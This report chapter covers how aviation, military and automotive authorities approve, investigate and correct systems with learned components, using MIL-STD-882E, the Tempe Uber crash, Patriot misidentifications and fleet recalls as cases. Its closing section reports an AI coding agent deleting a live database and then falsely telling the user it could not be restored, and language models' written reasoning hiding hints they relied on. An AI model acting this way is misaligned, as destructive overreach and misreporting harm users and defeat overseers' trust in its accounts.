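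A regulator could also respond to such an error by restricting the fleet instead of banning it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, until it had solved the problem, and Waymo declined. A licence with graded privileges would have let the regulator impose that restriction and leave the cars in service for the rest of the day, just as a pilot without an instrument rating may fly in clear weather but not in cloud.

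## Approving military systems

Civil and military authorities can both refuse to approve a system until its maker produces better evidence. But military authorities can also put the system into service with a known risk if an official of high enough rank accepts the risk in writing.

### Who approves what

In the United States, an armed aircraft with a learned component goes through four kinds of approval.

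| Approval | What officials decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Whether the aircraft can take off, fly and land safely within stated limits | A general, admiral or senior civilian in the service concerned |
| System safety | Which accident risks remain, and whether to accept them | Acquisition officials, at a rank that depends on the risk |
| Weapon review | Whether the weapon is lawful and, for some autonomous weapons, whether commanders keep enough control | Military lawyers and senior Pentagon officials |
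| Operational testing | Whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions | The services' test agencies, which a Pentagon office oversees |

Airworthiness approval is the military process closest to civil type certification. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires assessors to be independent of the programme buying the aircraft and of the commanders who want to fly it. They may build on an FAA certificate if they address any differences in equipment, use and operating environment. Unlike airlines, commanders also have an option when a mission cannot wait for an assessment. Under the policy, airworthiness authorities then give them a way to fly while taking practical steps to limit the risk.

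Operators must hold a military qualification or, for some civilians, an FAA qualification, and must keep their training and checks current. The policy sets no such qualification for software that takes over an operator's decisions.

Weapon review covers harm that armed forces intend to cause. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to check that each new weapon is lawful. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

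### Who signs for the risk

The main US military standard on accident risk is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Analysts give each hazard a severity and a probability. The worst severity, catastrophic, covers any accident that could kill or permanently disable someone or cost at least $10 million. Probabilities run from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A table converts each pair into a risk level. For a catastrophic accident the levels are:

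- frequent, probable or occasional: high risk
- remote: serious risk
- improbable: medium risk

The level of a risk determines which official may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the system's users must first agree to any serious or high risk.

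Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept a catastrophic accident with a probability just below one in a million, while a civil applicant has to keep each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion flight hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each military programme documents its own probability scale, which might cover an hour, a mission or the life of a vehicle. More importantly, MIL-STD-882E sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted, because it defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation.

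The standard is stricter about remedies, which it ranks. Designers should remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they should first try changing the design, then adding protective features, then adding warnings, and use training and procedures last. For hazards in the two most severe categories, they should avoid relying on training and procedures alone. Boeing relied on pilots to counter MCAS, which was the weakest kind of protection under this ranking.

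### Grading software by how much it controls

Like the civil guidelines, 882E grades software instead of assigning it a failure probability. Programmes combine severity and a control category into an index from 1 to 5. The control category describes how much the software can do before a person or another system can intervene.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
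|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no assured chance to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
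| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor safety tests.

Suppose an air defence battery has software that identifies incoming missiles and launches interceptors. The hazard is that it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and shoots it down, which is catastrophic. If the software fires by itself and nobody has time to stop it, it belongs in category 1 and gets index 1.

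Requiring an operator to confirm each launch is not enough to change the index from 1 to 2. Category 3, which would give an index of 2, covers commands that a person completes, but it also requires independent safeguards and more than one source of safety information. An operator who sees only the missile symbol that the software drew on the screen has no independent way to check it. The function then fits category 2, which includes displays that call for an immediate response from the operator, and its index remains 1. For the index to be 2, the operator would need other information, such as a link to air traffic controllers, and enough time to use it.

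The code analysis at index 1 would achieve little for a learned classifier, because the errors come from the weights. Under the standard, a programme that leaves out a task required at index 1 records the software's contribution as a high risk. The manager then either pays for the task or prepares a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk. A senior official can therefore accept a component that nobody knows how to analyse, but this acceptance is not evidence of how often the component fails.

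Khlaaf mentions one attempt to adapt 882E to language models, with new severity categories and new types of harm. The department has changed the standard only slightly since 2012. Change 1, from September 2023, responded to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a joint working group had found 62 gaps and would recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government one. If the department chose to revise it, the Air Force would write an 882F in stages. The US Air Force (2026) was still using 882E in May, and *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), an August paper on risk in defence systems, cites the 2023 edition.

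Some guidance on AI exists outside the standard. In *Workforce Development*, officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe an introductory course for safety engineers that draws on separate guidance about machine learning and levels of rigour. It includes a criticality index for learned functions.

### Airworthiness criteria for learned functions

For aircraft, assessors take their design criteria from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and tailor them to each programme. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learned functions typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying software. Programmes may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and the service advises them to consult its specialists early. Tailoring criteria in this way resembles the FAA's use of issue papers, except that when a design does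 not meet a criterion, the US Air Force can assess the resulting risk by the method in MIL-STD-882E and ask the appropriate official to accept it.

A new edition, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026) reports that it separates the checks a programme must finish before flight testing from those it can finish later. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), the consultancy Dayton Aerospace expected that the new edition would drop most criteria about development processes in favour of measurable results, and that existing contracts would stay with 516C.

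That change could help learned components, which do not fit conventional software processes. But it would make approval depend more on test results, which can't demonstrate very low failure rates. The 2022 advisory applies to every version of the handbook, so its warning still holds.

### Weapons policy and the testing offices

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those protecting a base from sudden missile attack, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. A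 weapon must be tested again if learning changes how it behaves. The current text dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's account of its February 2026 agreement with the department cites that edition.

The department has meanwhile reduced its capacity to check test results. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, and by law a major weapon cannot enter full-rate production until the director has reported on its operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. In August 2025 the department also placed its chief AI office under the official responsible for research and engineering.

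Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the obstacles to faster adoption and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It did not repeal MIL-STD-882E or Directive 3000.09, but both depend on evidence that someone has to collect and check.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers uses from target recognition to language models that handle personnel work. Confidence in a system must match how heavily people will rely on it, and the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. If a project's AI poses a major risk or worse, the project team should record why it chose AI over existing technology.

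JSP 936 also requires projects that buy civil robots to identify the "military delta", meaning the conditions the original designers did not plan for. A delivery drone that navigates well over a town may lose its way over a battlefield where smoke hides the landmarks and an enemy jams its signals. The project must test the AI in the new conditions and identify any additional risks.

Like the American standard, JSP 936 leaves room for judgement. A project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing and managing the extra risk. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers in security and defence. The ministry has appointed senior officers for responsible AI to help apply the directive, but interviewees called defence's ability to assure AI "nascent" and "not mature". One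 said that people see assurance as delaying delivery.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, its Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner climbing, but crew members mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them.

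The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. A sailor had picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport that the airliner had just left. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display and work out whether the airliner was climbing. Fogarty recommended studying how to show altitude on the large screens and how stress affects the crews of such complex ships.

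The design of the track numbering may also have contributed. The ships' linked computers had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a different aircraft. Later analysts suspected that someone looked up the old number and saw the other aircraft descending.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

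The British inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The inquiry made recommendations on the classification criteria, the rules for firing, crew training and the identification equipment.

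The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. It found that the system largely ran automatically and that crews had learned to trust it, which is consistent with research on complacency. It called for better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between air defence units, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

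The board also compared the number of friendly flights, about 41,000, with the number of Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged, which was nine. Suppose the software had taken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4 false missiles, compared with 9 real ones

Nearly a third of the missiles on the screen would then have been friendly aircraft, even though the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights. (The real figure would differ, because not every flight passed near a battery.)

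In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate radar data and shot down an airliner. A better display, or an automatic system using the same data, might have prevented this. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. A better display would only have shown the crews the wrong classification more clearly, but a sceptical operator might have held fire. Learned classifiers lead to this second kind of error more often than the first, so their operators need a second source of information and practice with false alarms.

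One of the British remedies, narrowing a written criterion, would be harder to apply to a learned classifier because it has no such criterion. Its developers would have to retrain it on the friendly flights it misclassified and then test it again.

### Clearing learned software to fly

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022 it began flying under the control of software agents that engineers had trained in simulators by trial and reward. By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said that engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that period.

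Officials could clear these flights without showing that the agents were reliable because the aircraft's own systems limited what the agents could do, an approach called run-time assurance. As an additional fallback, safety pilots on board could disconnect the agents, though DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

Military rules allow a narrower approval for trials. MIL-STD-882E defines event risk as the risk of one hardware and software configuration during one event, such as a test. An official can accept this risk without accepting it for a whole fleet. At the Air Force Test Center, authorised engineers can release modified aircraft for flight if the changes comply with MIL-HDBK-516C.

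The trials provide little evidence about reliability. Even 21 flawless flights could not rule out a failure rate of up to 13%, and the software changed so often that probably no single version flew that many.

In the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed fighters, the software that keeps the aircraft flying is separate from the software that carries out the mission. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A, and both first flew in 2025. Collins Aerospace supplies mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A, through an interface the government specifies. The mission software might request a turn toward a target, and the flight software would carry it out only if the aircraft could turn safely.

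Because the flight software is separate from the mission software, engineers can update the mission software without reapproving the whole aircraft, as with other run-time safeguards. The separation also helps after an accident, such as the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff in California in April 2026. Investigators can check whether the commands passing between the two parts were sound and use the result to decide which part to examine first. But the flight software cannot detect whether the mission software has chosen the wrong target. An aircraft can fly safely and still attack friendly troops, so the mission software needs its own hazard analysis and tests.

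### Does urgency justify lower thresholds?

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also kills people. An army that spends two more years testing a missile defence system may lose more soldiers in that time than the system's mistakes would have killed. In his 2026 strategy, Hegseth takes this view and tells his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

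In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and so lower the standard for military AI. In their view, how much harm to human life is acceptable should be decided through democratic deliberation, not by the people who build the technology. They trace today's thresholds for defence systems to the nuclear risk analyses of the Cold War, when governments also felt under pressure. They expect weaker thresholds to damage national security, since unreliable or insecure systems endanger the forces that depend on them.

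The argument is mainly against the military use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and it is strongest there. A classifier with a narrow job is easier to test. Established practice also makes some allowance for urgency, since MIL-STD-882E lets officials weigh safety against time, cost and military effectiveness.

But the argument from urgency depends on knowing how often the system fails. Suppose a learned defence system would stop 15% more of nine incoming missiles than the old one does, and each missile that gets through kills ten people. The system would save:

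9 × 0.15 × 10 = 13.5 lives

If each friendly aircraft the system shot down carried two people, the benefit would disappear at about seven aircraft. Over 41,000 friendly flights, that is one mistake in roughly 6,000. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 18,000 friendly flights without a mistake to support a lower rate. After 1,000 flights without a mistake, they still could not rule out a rate equivalent to 123 aircraft shot down over the 41,000 flights.

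An official who skips the testing to save time cannot know whether the system will save more lives than it takes. Engineers could collect much of the evidence quickly by running the classifier on live radar data with the launchers disconnected, since a busy air force makes thousands of friendly flights a week. If commanders needed the system sooner, an official could accept the risk for one software version at one base for a few weeks, and allow wider use only as the evidence grew.

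## Investigating accidents and correcting approved systems

Authorities approve a system based on predictions about how it will behave. When an accident shows that a prediction was wrong, investigators work out why. Authorities then use the findings to correct systems already in service and to change the rules for approving new ones.

### From an accident to a fix

The body that investigates an air accident is usually independent of the authority that approved the aircraft, so it can criticise the approval, as the NTSB did after the 737 MAX crashes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses and manufacturers have less reason to hide mistakes.

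Investigators rely heavily on recorders. A modern American airliner stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as speed and control positions, from the last 25 hours of flight, and a separate device records voices in the cockpit. Most mistakes never cause an accident, so authorities also collect confidential reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

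The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes but must leave it to regulators to order them. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, NTSB (2019) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to respond to its recommendations within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. An aviation authority can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may then fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. Carmakers recall faulty cars, but private owners can ignore the notice.

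### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety operator behind the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
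|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
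| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, many of them apparently stationary. The designers had also not accounted for jaywalking.

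When the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried about hard stops for false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately at the design limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about:

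√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

The car hit her at 39 mph. (The calculation assumes full braking at once. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and Uber later quadrupled that limit.)

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

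### Reason's layers and HFACS

James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An operator's last mistake is an active failure. Latent failures, such as poor supervision or a cut in the training budget, may exist for years before they contribute to an accident.

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, object that the theory never specified what the holes were. They drew up a list from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, which became the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The US military uses its own version, and Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, call HFACS one of the most widely adopted frameworks for analysing accidents.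 Here are its four levels, with the NTSB's findings on Tempe sorted into them:

| Level | What it covers | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations | Operator spent about a third of the drive looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show |
| Preconditions | Distraction, fatigue, poor teamwork, equipment that hinders people | Distraction, and complacency about the automation |
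| Unsafe supervision | Weak oversight, known problems left alone | Managers seldom checked the in-car video, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy |
| Organisational influences | Resources, climate, procedures | No safety division or formal safety plan; one operator per car instead of two |

Uber later put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds.

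The table does not mention the changing classifications. The nearest code in the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook* is for an automated system that created a hazardous condition, and it applies only if the automation affected a person's performance. An analyst could use it for the late alarm, or for reliable automation encouraging the operator to stop watching. It does not cover the changing classifications, because the operator could not see them and so they did not affect what she did.

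The handbook also tells investigators to look for equipment failures, separately from human ones. In Tempe, however, the system reported no fault in its sensors or computers. The software made an error in a driver's decision, which was neither a human failure nor a broken part. The NTSB's statement of probable cause similarly omits the classification problem, which appears only in the detailed findings. The statement covers the distracted operator, Uber's safety culture, the pedestrian and Arizona's weak oversight.

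### Whether analysts choose the same codes

Safety managers can use HFACS to compare accidents only if different analysts assign the same codes to the same facts. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable agreement. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), Ergai, Cohen and colleagues had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes of real accidents after a two-day workshop. The professionals' answers were consistent with one another and with the answers they gave two weeks later.

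Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, disputed the review. By his count, five of the six studies that specifically examined agreement between analysts found HFACS unreliable. He argued that overall scores looked good because analysts easily agree on codes that obviously do not apply.

For example, let two analysts each pick five of the 147 detailed codes in the military version of the time, with only one code in common. They agree on that code and on the 138 that neither picked:

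(1 + 138) ÷ 147 ≈ 95%

Corrected for chance with the formula used earlier for error consistency, their agreement is only about 0.17. Trained analysts can agree much more closely on the broad categories. Three of them scored about 0.64 in a hospital study by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*.

Shappell replied to Burnham that the military had added the detailed codes, and that trained analysts agree acceptably on the 19 main categories. The evidence supports this distinction, but Shappell and Wiegmann invented HFACS and co-wrote all three favourable studies. Ergai's participants also received causes already extracted from accident reports, whereas a real investigator has to find them first. The Air Force stopped applying its codes to less serious ground accidents in October 2015.

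### CAST and the control structure

Nancy Leveson developed both the hazard analysis method STPA and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method for investigating accidents. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST and HFACS among four widely used methods of this kind. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compare the search for a single root cause to "whack a mole", in which people fix symptoms and then have the same accident again.

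CAST analysts first establish what happened and which hazard was involved. They then draw the control structure, which includes every person, organisation and device that should have kept the hazard in check, with their commands and feedback. For each controller, they ask what it did and why that seemed right given the information it had. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication. The NTSB's facts about Tempe fit into such an analysis as follows:

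| Controller | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Continued toward the woman without emergency braking | Each new classification erased her track, so the predicted path was wrong |
| Operator | Looked away from the road | The automation rarely needed her, nobody sat beside her, and the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's engineers | Held back emergency braking and switched off Volvo's | They were worried about false alarms and interference between the two systems, and relied on the operator |
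| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos | A new tablet had simplified the work, and no dedicated safety manager assessed the risk |
| Arizona's officials | Let Uber test without reviewing its safeguards | State rules did not require an application |

The changing classification is now in the first row, which suggests keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber did this. The table also shows how the decisions interacted, since the engineers relied on an attentive operator but the managers removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses Tempe to argue that designers and operators need matching mental models of a system.

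CAST includes the classification error but doesn't explain why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The method has no fixed list of codes, so its results are harder to compare across accidents, and they depend on what analysts include in the diagram. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's approach is useful for AI and cautions that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), one practical advantage is that investigators can start from the developers' STPA diagram if one exists.

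The criminal case covered much less of this structure. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### One flaw in every copy, one fix for all

Investigators can come close to recreating the moment of a frozen model's mistake by feeding it the recorded inputs and changing one thing at a time. They cannot do this with a pilot. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber ran this test itself, and its engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different accident.

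Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe ran the same software, so they all had the same flaw. A shared flaw can also affect a large fleet, as in the Airbus A320 family recall of late 2025, although that case involved conventional software. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected a computer that moves the elevators and ailerons, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data.

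On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to correct affected aircraft before flying passengers in them again. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family in service. For most of them, engineers only had to reload an earlier software version, which took a few hours. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

Software can be corrected faster and more uniformly than pilots can be retrained, and new instructions to pilots do not always work, as the second 737 MAX crash showed. But a software flaw shared across aircraft can take thousands of them out of service at once.

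The driverless taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shared a flaw. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. An attentive human driver would very probably have kept the car still and got out to look.

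Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles would probably not have such a crash:

e^(−5 ÷ 10) ≈ 61% chance of none

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which took its whole driverless fleet off the state's roads, not just the car that crashed. State officials said Cruise had at first shown them video that ended at the initial stop, before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Even when an autonomous system records its errors in detail, investigators depend on its owner to hand over the records.

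### What to record

On the hypothetical airliner, an ordinary flight recorder would show where the aircraft went but not what its landing aid's camera saw. To investigate a wrong runway position, engineers would need:

- the camera images and the time of each
- the exact version of the network and of the code that prepares its images
- the runway corners it marked, with any confidence score
- what the display showed and how the pilots responded

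At ten images a second and one megabyte per image, 25 hours of recording would take up 900 gigabytes. Saving only the last three minutes of each approach would reduce this to 1.8 gigabytes per landing. The airline could store less by recording only when a monitor raises an alarm, but it would have no images of the errors that the monitor missed.

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to log when they switch on, when they ask the driver to take over, and other events. Such a log helps establish whether the system or the human was driving, but it would not have revealed the changing classifications in the Tempe crash.

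In its AI guidance, EASA expects applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain how the system behaved and how the user interacted with it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes similar records for AI agents. The record of each action would include the evidence the agent used, its uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action.

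### Watching for drift

A frozen network can perform worse as the world around it changes, which engineers call drift. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) recommend monitoring systems in service for gaps between what developers predicted and what happens. EASA also wants applicants to use service data to check whether the assumptions behind an approval still hold.

An overall error rate can hide worsening performance at a single airport. Suppose the landing aid gives a poor position on 1% of approaches, which engineers detect by comparing it with the aircraft's recorded track. Over 10,000 approaches they expect about 100 poor positions, so 110 would not look unusual. But suppose 12 of those came from 200 approaches to one airport, where they would expect two. At the normal rate, the chance of getting at least 12 is less than one in 500,000. The cause might be a change at the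 airport, such as a repainted runway.

This works because poor positions are fairly common. If a dangerous error happens only once in 100,000 approaches, its rate could double before anyone saw enough cases to notice, so engineers also need to watch for smaller errors and changes in the images.

### When a retrained model needs a new approval

Under FAA rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major. Developers who retrain a network would almost certainly have to test it again to show that its reliability was unaffected.

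The evidence an authority needs should depend on the update. Returning to an earlier approved version, as most A320 operators did, requires little new evidence if the rest of the aircraft still works with it. If developers retrain the network for the same operating domain, they should repeat the verification on images they did not use for training. If they extend the domain to snow, they are making a new claim and also need new data.

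The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a plan with its original application, specifying which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An aviation authority could similarly let developers retrain the landing aid for new airports, as long as each version performs at least as well as the previous one at every airport already covered.

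A plan agreed in advance would get corrections into service sooner, but tests that the developers chose beforehand might miss a new kind of error. On the A320, returning to earlier software removed the vulnerability, so a later update had introduced it. Such a plan is therefore easier to justify for a function whose required failure rate engineers can demonstrate again after each update.

### Whether a model's reasons count as testimony

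Investigators check what people tell them in interviews against other evidence. The Tempe operator told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and was using the car's tablet moments before the crash. Tablet data showed no such use, and a television show had been streaming on her account throughout the trip.

A runway network cannot give reasons, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its action. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions containing hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. A language model's account of the facts can also be wrong. After deleting the live database, Replit's coding agent wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored.

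Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is probably better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, just as a cockpit voice recording is better evidence than a pilot's memory. Investigators can test a model's stated reason by experiment. If a model writes that it chose runway 27 Left because the controller said "left", investigators can remove that word and rerun the case a hundred times. If the model chooses 27 Left just as often without it, the word was probably not the reason.
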